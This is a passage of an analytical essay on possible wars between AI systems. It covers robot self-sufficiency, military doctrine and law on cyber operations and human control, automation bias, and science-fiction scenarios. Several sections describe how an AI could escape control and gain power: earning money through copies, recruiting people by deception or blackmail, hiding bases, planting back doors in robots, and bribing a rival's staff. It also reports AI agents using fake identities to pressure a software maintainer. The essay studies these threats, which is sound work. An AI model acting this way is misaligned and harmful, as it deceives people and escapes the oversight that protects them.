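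Needing people gives an AI system a good reason not to kill everybody, but less reason to avoid killing some of them. It could do without most people if the ones it needed survived, and it doesn't need its rival's workers. Two AI systems that bought chips from the same factories in Taiwan would both lose if a war destroyed those factories. But if only one of them had stockpiled chips, it might gain from destroying the factories.

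Shared dependence also makes physical war more harmful to both sides, which in Fearon's model widens the range of settlements they would both prefer to fighting. This dependence does less to discourage network attacks that leave the factories and their workers unharmed.

An AI system might also be wrong about how much it needs people. Cotra expects a period in which AI systems and robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. A system that overestimated its independence might start a war and then be unable to repair its power station without human help.

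### Could robots build robots?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI systems could do without people. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist who covers robots and self-driving cars, thinks there is a less than 10 per cent chance of it happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

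Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly their software, which is improving quickly and could make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades, whereas a robot whose joints needed factory repairs every week wouldn't be worth using.

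Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. If everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. He admits he doesn't know the industry well. Cotra replies that chip companies have good reason to train AI systems on this work while people still do it, because they can't make chips fast enough to meet demand. She adds that a capable system could also learn by trial and error, as people do.

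Lee's strongest point may be that robots will do 99 per cent of many jobs but still need a person for the exceptions. If a supply chain includes 200 jobs, and each has a 99 per cent chance of running for a week without human help, the chance that all 200 do is about 13 per cent. Stockpiles would give the robots time to solve some problems themselves, but a few people would have a lot of work to do.

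Estimates of how many people AI systems would need also differ. Cotra suggests that AI systems with millions of robots might need only thousands of unskilled workers, who would wear cameras and earpieces so that the AI could tell them what to do. Lee thinks tens of millions is more likely, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world and somebody in Chile would have to fix a problem at a mine there. But he agrees that AI systems could run a society of obedient humans a decade or more before they could manage without any.

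Cotra also describes a route that doesn't depend on humanoid robots. AI systems far more intelligent than people might direct laboratory work to produce tiny, perhaps partly biological, machines that can copy themselves. Lee thinks this could take decades, and today's robots provide very little evidence about who is right.

### General-purpose robots in 2026

Manufacturers are already selling humanoid robots in large numbers, though counts differ. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier (City News Service, *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*). A Chinese industry report claims that China alone shipped more than 40,000 in the same six months (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). Another firm counted about 38,000 worldwide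 in nine months, which is hard to reconcile with the Chinese figure (Vedomosti, *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*, 2026).

Most of the recent growth has come from robots that serve the public in places such as shops and amusement parks. Vedomosti reports that their use in factories and warehouses is still mostly experimental.

Some of the experiments involve work that AI systems would need done. At a Shanghai trade fair in autumn 2026, robots assembled AI servers and inserted the optical parts that connect machines in a data centre. One company's robot arms plugged memory cards into running servers, and a factory in the city already uses that company's system to install them. But robots at trade fairs do tasks their makers have prepared, and Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) quotes industry insiders who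 warn that making many robots is not the same as keeping them in steady use.

Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026) reports that IDC expects annual robot shipments to reach 750,000 by 2030. If the total for 2026 is about 50,000, shipments would have to roughly double every year. If they kept doubling, manufacturers would have shipped a total of 100 million robots by about 2036, which is when Cotra thinks AI systems will probably be self-sufficient. So the number of robots alone doesn't rule out her forecast. But Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to produce robots on that scale after somebody builds one that can do what a person can, and he thinks we are nowhere near building one yet.

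### How a system without a body could get money and recruits

Until robots are good enough, an AI system could use people instead. Holden Karnofsky describes how in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes about AI systems that cooperate to overthrow humanity.

He supposes that training the first AI system with human-level skills takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computers that trained it could then run about 300 million copies for a year. The copies could earn money by trading on financial markets or inventing things, and use it to rent more computers.

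An AI system could also recruit people through promises, deception or blackmail. These people could rent servers and buy property in their own names, so that the system's base would look like an ordinary business. There the system could run factories that make robots and weapons. It might also get people to build hidden back doors into robots made for other customers, so that it could later take control of those robots. If armed forces had already put AI in charge of their drones, the system could skip many of these steps.

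Karnofsky calls this account speculative. It also assumes that the AI systems work together, which rivals would not. An AI system that discovered its rival's secret base could report it to the police or the rival's bank. AI systems at war with each other might therefore find it harder to build up hidden forces than cooperating ones would. But if they worked openly for governments or companies, they could ask their owners to hire people and buy equipment.

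The plan also depends on banks, property law and a working economy. An AI system that relied on them would have another reason to avoid a destructive war, at least until it had the equipment.

### Fake people and persuasive machines

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, someone who decides which changes go into a program that others rely on. Influencing one maintainer can give an attacker a way into thousands of machines. Human attackers appear to have used the same tactic against the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Accounts that were probably fake complained that he was too slow, and he gave more control to a helpful contributor, who later added a back door that another programmer discovered in 2024.

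AI systems might not need fake identities to be persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Other participants chatted with an AI about something unrelated, for comparison. The table shows how far each group of humans shifted opinions relative to those chats, and how much further the AI systems shifted them:

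| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. Even after coaching that included practice against the AI, they trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

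In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. But when the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They also found no lasting effect on donations.

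This is limited evidence that AI could recruit saboteurs. The participants had volunteered for online studies, and it is much easier to give away 20 pence than to risk prison. The effect fading might matter less for recruitment, since an engineer may only need to open a door once. An AI system could also approach a huge number of people, but that would be hard to hide. If it contacted 10,000 people, ten agreed to help and only 1 per cent of the others reported it, the authorities would still receive about 100 warnings. Offering ordinary paid work without explaining its purpose would probably attract less attention.

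### A rival's workers as targets

An AI system could also target the people its rival depends on. An owner can restore deleted weights from a backup, but not an engineer who has resigned or died. States already attack people for this reason. Assassins killed four Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, and Israel killed more in its attacks of June 2025. In Ukraine, both armies target drone pilots as well as drones.

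The value of such attacks depends on how easily the rival could replace the people. If Lee is right about chip factories, a few specialists may know things that nobody has written down. But a factory can keep running without them until something breaks, so losing them might do little harm in a war of a few weeks. Losing the people who operate a power station could stop a data centre much sooner.

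Killing people would also attract attention. Police and governments would investigate a series of murders even if they had ignored a series of computer failures, and they might shut down both AI systems. An attacker that wanted to stay hidden would have more reason to bribe, blackmail or deceive the rival's staff, or offer them better jobs, than to kill them. If each of the 108 people behind a drone patrol had an independent 1 per cent chance of accepting a bribe, the chance that at least one would accept would be about 66 per cent. However, not all of them could do serious damage, and anyone who refused could report the offer.

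Attacks of this kind can be hard to classify as either cyber or physical. An engineer who gives a password to a fake colleague online enables a cyber intrusion. If the fake colleague instead persuades the engineer to wreck a cooling pump with a hammer, the damage is physical, even though the attacker only sent messages.

The rival could require two people to approve any dangerous action, so that bribing one wouldn't be enough. It could also replace its staff with robots, which nobody can bribe or blackmail, but that would expose it more to attacks through the network.

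## What do military doctrine and law say about cyber operations and human control?

Armed forces have written rules on how to combine cyber operations with other attacks and on who must approve the use of force. Governments wrote them for human armies, so the rules are weak evidence of how AI systems with their own goals would behave. But an AI system fighting for a state would at first be subject to these rules, and the people who wrote them probably knew about secret cyber operations that outside scholars can't study.

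### Cyberspace as one domain among several

Doctrine is a military's official guidance on how to fight. The main public American text on cyber operations is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (2018), or JP 3-12. It treats cyberspace as a domain of military operations, like land, sea, air and space. Cyberspace depends on the other four domains because its cables and servers are located in them. According to JP 3-12, commanders combine most cyber operations with other operations, and achieving a military objective through cyber operations alone is possible but "not the norm".

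JP 3-12 also describes difficulties that help explain this. Attackers can't count on getting into the network they want, and may need to be physically close to a network that is cut off from others. Using a flaw may also reveal it to the enemy, which makes it less useful next time. The Pentagon revised the text in December 2022 but didn't publish the new version. DefenseScoop's *New DoD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023) reports that the new version uses the term "expeditionary cyberspace operations" for those in which cyber forces must deploy in the physical world. An example would be a team driving up to a power station to get into its wireless network.

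The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide cyberspace into a physical layer of hardware, a logical layer of software and data, and a layer of user accounts and other online identities. An AI system's chips belong to the physical layer and its weights to the logical one. The Joint Chiefs write that only a cyber capability can engage a target in the logical layer, but weights may still be vulnerable to bombs. Iran's drones permanently destroyed customers' data in Bahrain by wrecking the machines that held it.

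Holding a position also works differently in cyberspace. An army that seizes a hill keeps the enemy off it, but an attacker in a network may need only a hidden foothold, and both sides can occupy the same machine without knowing it. Two AI systems could in principle run on one server, each unaware of the other, though the server's owner could still lock both out.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations* (2020) similarly says that offensive cyber operations can stand alone or accompany other operations, and that troops may have to give hackers access to a particular device. It counts moving data away from a threat as a form of manoeuvre, which would include an AI system copying its weights to a safer site. It doesn't count bombing a computer system as a cyber operation.

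NATO also says that a cyber attack can affect computers in several countries within milliseconds, but that preparing one against a complex target can take much longer than preparing a conventional weapon. This fits the 19 months that Russia's hackers spent on their first attack on Ukraine's power grid. NATO relies on its members for offensive cyber operations, and each member keeps command of its own hackers.

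The UK Ministry of Defence's *Doctrine bitesize AJP 01* summarises a later text that calls the general approach "multi-domain operations", meaning coordinated efforts across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. These texts are good evidence that professional planners expect cyber operations to work best alongside force. They are weaker evidence about AI systems, because a military that already owns aircraft and infantry will naturally plan to use them, and the public versions of these texts predate AI agents that could carry out long attacks by themselves.

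### The person on the scene with a gun

The American admiral J. C. Wylie gave a more general reason to doubt that attacks from a distance can decide a war. In *Military Strategy* (1967), he argued that the aim of war is some degree of control over the enemy, and that destroying things doesn't necessarily bring control. He wrote that "the ultimate determinant in war is the man on the scene with the gun", though an enemy may give in before this soldier arrives if his arrival seems inevitable.

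Wylie also distinguished between sequential campaigns, in which each step depends on the last, and cumulative ones, in which many separate actions add up. An army's advance across a country is sequential, while the American submarine campaign against Japan's merchant ships was cumulative, because no single sinking mattered much. Most hacking looks cumulative, and Wylie knew of no major war won by a cumulative campaign alone. A strike that deleted every copy of a rival would be an exception, because it would leave no opponent to control.

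Ground robots have done some of the work of armed soldiers in Ukraine, where they have held a position and taken prisoners, though people were steering or maintaining them. Controlling a human population would be much harder for robots than guarding a rival's data centre.

Robots might also be hacked, which Wylie didn't need to consider. If a rival could hack the robots guarding a building, whoever controlled their software would have the final power, and the fight would again be over computer networks.

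### When a cyber attack counts as an armed attack

Under the United Nations Charter, a state may use force in self-defence if it suffers an armed attack. NATO judges cyber operations by their scale and effects, so a cyber operation could count as an armed attack if a bomb that did the same harm would. The factors include how severe the harm is, whether the victim can reverse it, how quickly and directly it follows from the operation, and whether it affects critical infrastructure.

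Applied to attacks on an AI system, the test might give these results:

| Cyber operation | Would it count as an armed attack? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a rival's weights | Generally not | It only gathers information |
| Shutting down a data centre for a day | Probably not | The disruption is temporary |
| Shutting it down just before a missile strike | Possibly | It helps a conventional attack |
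| Wrecking a power station's turbines | Possibly, depending on the scale | The damage resembles that from a bomb |
| Deleting the last copy of the weights | Unclear | The loss is permanent and costly, but no object breaks |

The last case matters most for a war between AI systems, and lawyers have disagreed about similar ones. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial study of international law and cyber operations, reports that its experts couldn't agree on whether crashing a major stock exchange would be an armed attack. France's defence ministry said in 2019 that considerable economic damage could be enough. On that view, deleting a model that cost billions to train might justify a military response.

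The Lieber Institute's *Noteworthy Releases of International Cyber Law Positions* (2020) treats the NATO text as a statement of the allies' legal views and says that only states can resolve the many legal questions that remain unclear. The allies also disagree on some points. Britain formally objected to passages suggesting that a cyber operation too minor to count as force might still violate another country's sovereignty.

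This right of self-defence belongs to states, so one company couldn't invoke it to bomb another company's servers. It is unclear who would be responsible if an AI system attacked without being instructed to. NATO attributes a non-state group's actions to a state if that state has effective control over them. A government that had lost control of its AI system might argue that it wasn't responsible, but the victim might not believe the government had lost control.

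### Chinese writing on "intelligentized" war

Chinese military writers describe a shift from "informatized" war, based on networks and data, to "intelligentized" war, in which AI does much of the sensing, planning and fighting. They expect intelligentized war to combine physical attacks with cyber operations and attempts to influence how the enemy thinks.

Some military thinkers expect combat to become too fast for people. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study for the Center for a New American Security, cites Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's command college. Chen predicted that human minds would eventually be unable to keep up with a changing battle, and that armies would have to hand most decisions to machines. The study's title refers to this turning point, or "singularity".

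This is theory, and official Chinese policy is more cautious. The government's 2019 defence white paper says only that intelligent warfare is "on the horizon". In October 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up the development of uncrewed and intelligent combat capabilities. Neither statement commits China to letting machines decide whom to attack. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), based on dozens of Chinese-language articles, found that Chinese defence experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and unreliable AI.

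China's position at the UN would nevertheless leave it a lot of freedom. In a 2022 paper it called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five features, including that people can't stop the weapon once it starts. A weapon that chose its own targets but that people could still stop would apparently fall outside the ban.

Chen's turning point would probably come at different times for different decisions. If two systems defending their networks can each act ten times a second, one can make 100 moves in the ten seconds a person takes to approve a single move by the other. But a government can spend weeks deciding whether to bomb a data centre, because the data centre doesn't move.

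### What the Pentagon requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test these weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some weapons are exempt from that review, such as operator-supervised weapons that defend a base against sudden attack.

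The directive doesn't require constant control of a weapon or a person's approval for each strike. According to Just Security, nobody has formally defined "appropriate levels", and American diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate because the right amount of judgement depends on the circumstances. These include what the weapon does, where it operates, how much time there is and how it might fail. An operator might reasonably supervise an anti-missile gun on a ship more loosely than a drone over a city.

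There are no reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, though the Pentagon hasn't directly ruled it out. Just Security also points out that it isn't clear how the directive applies to AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to a commander. With such agents, a person could approve every strike even though software had largely planned the war.

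The directive is the best-known American policy on human control, but it excludes cyberspace capabilities. This leaves an even larger gap for the kind of conflict that some writers expect between AI systems. The directive's reviews would apply to an autonomous drone built to destroy a data centre's transformers but not to an autonomous program built to delete the model weights stored there. Other American rules do govern cyber attacks.

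### Changes in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on the future. A person starts each action in current systems, but the chapter describes future systems in which AI does so while people monitor it. It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is close to Chen's prediction, but it comes from an official American text.

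The same text warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and says commanders remain responsible for what happens in their area whatever tools they use. It calls for clear ethical guidelines for military AI but doesn't provide any.

In June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline had passed by late September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the update. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the memorandum will speed up AI adoption while keeping systems controllable and lines of accountability clear.

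The Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command will supply robotic and autonomous systems to the rest of the military under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times. The command was still being set up two months after its announcement, when officials issued guidance with deadlines for the next steps (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The United States already has a separate Cyber Command, so it may end up with one organisation for autonomous machines and another for hacking, even though its doctrine calls for using the two together.

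### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon used Anthropic's AI on its classified networks, including for operations against Iran, but in February 2026 the two had a dispute over limits on its use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to "fully autonomous weapons". NDTV reports that the company insisted the technology isn't yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

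Better technology could resolve the first objection, so a company that made only that one might drop it after a few years of successful tests. The second objection would still apply to a weapon that never made a mistake.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. If that's true, Anthropic was refusing something the Pentagon wasn't doing. But the Pentagon might want the option later, and the revised targeting doctrine suggests it does. It might also object to a supplier deciding how the military can use the products it buys.

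The June memorandum gives the government more power over AI suppliers. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Officials might apply this to a supplier that insists on its own limits on how its AI is used. Even so, a company that trains a model can influence its behavior in ways that a contract doesn't reveal, so the company, as well as the person who approves a strike, has some control over the weapon.

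### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. They decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

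The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement. Campaigners were less impressed. One said it amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

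Supporters of a treaty have another route. In October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where no country has a veto. In the 1990s, governments frustrated with the same convention negotiated a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside it. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and they might not join a treaty on autonomous weapons either.

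Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might hardly affect a war between AI systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A predictable robot that attacked only other robots and electrical transformers would be restricted but not banned. Software that deleted a rival AI's weights might not count as a weapon under the treaty.

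### Does a person's approval mean control?

Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person has no time to think. During the Iraq war in 2003, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. Its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and little to go on except the system's mistaken classification. They shot the jet down, killing both airmen.

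A large number of targets can have the same effect. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted unnamed intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI system that marked people as militants during the war in Gaza. The officers said they had often spent about 20 seconds on each person it marked, mostly to check that the target was a man, and that they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military disputed this account and said its analysts had to verify each target independently.

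Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets a day and 100 of them are wrong. One officer spending 20 seconds on each target can approve the whole list in under six hours. Checking each target for ten minutes would take about 167 hours, or 21 officers working eight-hour shifts. A military that bought the system to save staff would be tempted to choose the 20-second reviews, and it could still truthfully say that a person had approved every strike.

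People also tend to accept a machine's advice even when they have time to question it, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid. When the aid failed to report a problem, students using it missed the problem 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without an aid. Students with the aid followed its wrong advice about 65 per cent of the time, although their other instruments were correct.

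More recent experiments came closer to a military decision. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024), participants briefly saw images of targets marked as allies or enemies, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot gave them advice that was actually random. When the advice contradicted their choice, participants changed their minds 58 per cent of the time in one experiment and 67 per cent in another. Their initial choices were right about 70 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell to about 50 per cent after they heard the advice.

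In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task and found that automation bias was worst among people who knew only a little about AI. Training may therefore help, though the participants were volunteers rather than soldiers, and no lives depended on their answers.

Deferring to a machine can be sensible if it is usually right. Suppose a person identifies targets correctly 70 per cent of the time, a machine does so 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree about 32 per cent of the time, and the machine is right in 89 per cent of those cases. A reviewer trying to minimise mistakes would therefore nearly always side with the machine and catch hardly any of its errors. A second opinion of this kind becomes less useful as the machine improves.

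The military says that people still make the final decisions, and that these go beyond approving strikes. Commanders also decide which targets matter, which weapons to send and when to stop. A person may notice something that the machine isn't set up to detect, such as a school next to a naval base. The Pentagon is investigating a strike that hit such a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could help prevent such mistakes, for example by automatically comparing a planned target with public maps and flagging it for a person to recheck. Using AI to check human decisions, as well as having people check the AI's output, seems more useful than having a tired officer approve a longer list of targets.

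This reply is most convincing for attacks that allow time for thought. A government could spend days consulting lawyers and several officials about whether to bomb a rival's data centre. It couldn't review each move by software that was defending or attacking a network in the same way. People could choose the target and set limits in advance, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign did, but the software would make most of the decisions during the operation.

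## Which science-fiction assumptions about machine war hold up?

Science-fiction stories about wars run by machines depend on assumptions about supply, communications and bargaining. We can compare those assumptions with the evidence, although the stories can't show what real AI systems would do.

### One mind and an army of robots

In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), a computer system called Skynet controls American defences, decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. Its machines then hunt the survivors. By 2029 the human resistance has beaten Skynet, which sends a robot disguised as a man back to 1984 to kill the resistance leader's mother before he is born.

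*In considering runaway AGI scenarios, is Terminator all that inaccurate?*, an anonymous forum post, notes that Skynet's army in the film includes aircraft and tank-like vehicles as well as humanlike robots. It argues that a human shape suits a robot that has to search places with cellars, attics and locked doors. Two AI systems fighting over a data centre would have less use for such robots, because wheels work well on level floors and a human disguise would not fool a machine.

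Jamming is a bigger problem for the idea of a single mind. If Skynet steered every machine by radio, an enemy could stop the whole army by blocking the signals. Giving each machine enough software to fight alone would avoid this, but Skynet would then have to trust thousands of separate minds. The machines in the films fall somewhere in between. A resistance fighter describes the patrol machines as "not too bright", and in the longer cut of *Terminator 2* (1991) a robot explains that Skynet turns off its robots' ability to learn when it sends them out alone. That would help keep them obedient but make them worse at coping with surprises.

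Skynet also seems to have no backup that survives its defeat, which is odd for a system that could easily copy itself. The forum post suggests that Skynet might have feared its own copies. Commenters imagined one AI system spread over two continents when the connection between them breaks. One argued that each half should strike first because it can no longer check the other's goals. Another replied that neither half has much to fear, because a twin with the same goals would carry on the work if it won.

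The reply seems stronger, at least for a short break. If each half thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the other's goals have changed, and an attack has a 10 per cent chance of destroying both, attacking is the greater danger. This argument would weaken the longer the halves stayed apart and modified themselves.

### Factories that run themselves

Skynet has to build its robot factories without global supply chains. Philip K. Dick imagined similar factories earlier, in "Second Variety" (1953). During a war between American and Soviet forces, underground factories make "claws", small robots with spinning blades that kill anyone who isn't wearing a protective wrist tab. The factories redesign the robots without human help and start making some that look like people, including a wounded soldier and a boy with a teddy bear. These get into the bunkers of both armies. At the end, an American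 officer realises that one variety has designed a bomb to destroy the others.

Dick says little about where the steel, electronics and electricity come from. A 1980 NASA study of a Moon factory that could copy itself estimated that the factory might make 90 to 96 per cent of what it needed, and that people would have to send the rest from Earth, including complex electronics. Even at 96 per cent, each new 100-tonne factory would need 4 tonnes of outside parts, and growing from one factory to 1,024 would take about 4,100 tonnes. An AI system at war would have to get such parts from people or from a much larger automated economy.

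In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety", the fighting between robot varieties is more believable than the factories that build them. If separate factories redesign their robots and nobody checks the results, the robots could end up with different goals. But Dick doesn't explain what they are fighting over. Robots whose only goal was to kill people would have no reason to fight each other unless they competed for materials such as steel.

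### Rival computers that join forces

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States seals a computer inside a mountain and gives it sole control of the country's nuclear missiles. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian. The two computers demand a link, invent a language that nobody else understands and begin to act as one. When the governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile at the other's country. The governments restore the link too late to save a Soviet town. Colossus then has its opponents killed and promises humanity peace in return for obedience.

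The computers join forces easily because their goals are nearly the same. Each government built its computer to prevent an attack, and one computer in charge of both arsenals can do that better than two that threaten each other. If each had aimed to gain power for its own country, they would have had to agree on how to divide it, as in any merger between AI systems.

Colossus's threats are fairly realistic too, because a missile is much better for coercion than a hidden cyber weapon. Colossus has no robots, so people still maintain its missiles and secretly try to disarm them during routine work. Colossus finds out, as it probably would in reality. If the crews had to disable 400 missiles and each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of discovery, they would finish undetected only about 2 per cent of the time.

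The least likely step is the first one in the plot, where a government gives up the power to overrule its own computer. The Soviet Union came fairly close in the 1980s with its Perimeter system, which could pass on launch authority if a nuclear attack had cut off the leadership. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to take the final step. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, though their statement didn't cover computers that advise them.

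### Wars fought through human agents

The television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) comes closest to depicting a war between AI systems. Harold Finch, a programmer, builds the Machine, which watches everyone to predict terrorist attacks. A private company later acquires a rival system, Samaritan, and persuades the American government to give Samaritan access to surveillance data. Each system sends people to spy on and kill the other's agents, while the public knows almost nothing about the war.

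This use of human proxies is plausible, since AI systems without good robots would need people to act for them. In one storyline, the Machine sets up a company whose employees type pages of code into computers all day. They don't know that they are restoring its memory, which Finch programmed it to erase every night. The series is less convincing when agents who know what they are doing rarely go to the police or the press, because a secret war with that many participants would be hard to keep quiet.

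The Machine later hides by spreading itself across devices attached to electricity poles, and Samaritan manipulates the power supply to drive it out. Today's large AI models couldn't run like this, because their chips have to exchange data constantly and links between distant poles would be far too slow. But they could store spare copies of their weights there.

The ending is more realistic because one surviving copy is enough to keep the war going. Finch releases a virus that destroys Samaritan across the world's networks, but one copy escapes to a satellite, and the Machine has to send a copy of itself after it. Of these five works, this is the most like the silent war that A. Nobody describes, yet even here the two systems rely heavily on armed people.

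### War without battles

In the *Star Trek* episode "A Taste of Armageddon" (1967), the planets Eminiar and Vendikar have been at war for 500 years without dropping a bomb. Computers simulate the attacks and calculate who would have died, and those people have a day to report to a machine that kills them. The two planets adopted this system so that their cities and culture would survive. When Captain Kirk destroys Eminiar's war computers, its leaders must choose between real war and peace talks, and they choose the talks.

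Some people hope machines could fight wars in which nobody dies. In *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) mention the argument that drones could fight each other to show which nation would win a real war. They think this would be a major improvement on war today if it went no further, but warn that the technology would be close to what is needed for drones that kill people on a huge scale.

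The side that loses a contest between drones can still fight. On Eminiar, people obey the computers because Vendikar will use real bombs if they don't. A drone contest would need a similar threat to make the loser accept the result.

In Fearon's model, such a harmless contest can settle a large dispute only if a real war would be very damaging. Suppose each side would have an even chance of winning a war for a prize worth 1, and the war would do each side damage worth 0.2. Going to war is then worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to the loser of the contest, so it will refuse any result that leaves it with less than 0.3. The contest can therefore decide only whether a side gets 0.3 or 0.7. If the damage to each side were only 0.02, the contest could decide only between 0.48 and 0.52.

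Repeating the contest can give the loser a reason to accept defeat. Suppose the two sides compete every year for that year's whole prize, each with an even chance of winning, and a war would end the contests for good. If the war would cause each side a loss equal to a fifth of the combined value of all present and future prizes, the loser does better to accept defeat as long as it values next year's prize at 60 per cent or more of this year's. If the loss would be only a fiftieth, it has to value next year's prize at 96 per cent or more. Eminiar and Vendikar could keep their contest going for 500 years partly because no single attack gave either planet a lasting advantage. AI systems might find it harder to accept defeat in a contest for chips, because the winner could use them to become stronger before the next one.

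Unlike a simulation, a battle between real drones destroys part of the loser's forces. If losing its drones cuts a side's chance of winning a real war from 50 to 15 per cent, and that war would do it harm equal to 20 per cent of the value of winning, it can expect to do worse by fighting on than by giving up everything in dispute, so it should accept almost any terms. But a country that has lost its drones still has soldiers, and its citizens may refuse to be ruled by the winner. An AI system might have nothing left to fight with, so a drone battle could be more decisive between two AI systems than between two countries. It would also be less like a game, because the loser would be unable to resist whatever the winner did next.

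A simulation can only change what each side believes about its chances. For a simulation to do that well, both sides would have to enter their real weapons and plans, but each would have good reason to hide its best ones. The loser could then claim, perhaps truthfully, that it would have won with the weapons or plans it had hidden.

### Hired armies

Renaissance Italy is a possible precedent for war with few deaths. Its cities hired professional captains, called *condottieri*, who brought their own soldiers. Niccolò Machiavelli claimed in his *Florentine Histories* that these soldiers hardly hurt each other. He wrote that only one man died at the battle of Anghiari in 1440, trampled after he fell from his horse, and that nobody died at Molinella in 1467.

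Historians have rejected these figures. In 1913, Willibald Block examined the supposedly bloodless battles and found that many had been bloody. Michael Mallett, in *Mercenaries and Their Masters* (1974), put the deaths at Anghiari at about 900. Machiavelli had a reason to make hired soldiers look useless, because he wanted Florence to replace them with a citizen militia. The militia he organised did no better. Spanish troops broke through it at Prato in 1512 and killed thousands of people in the town.

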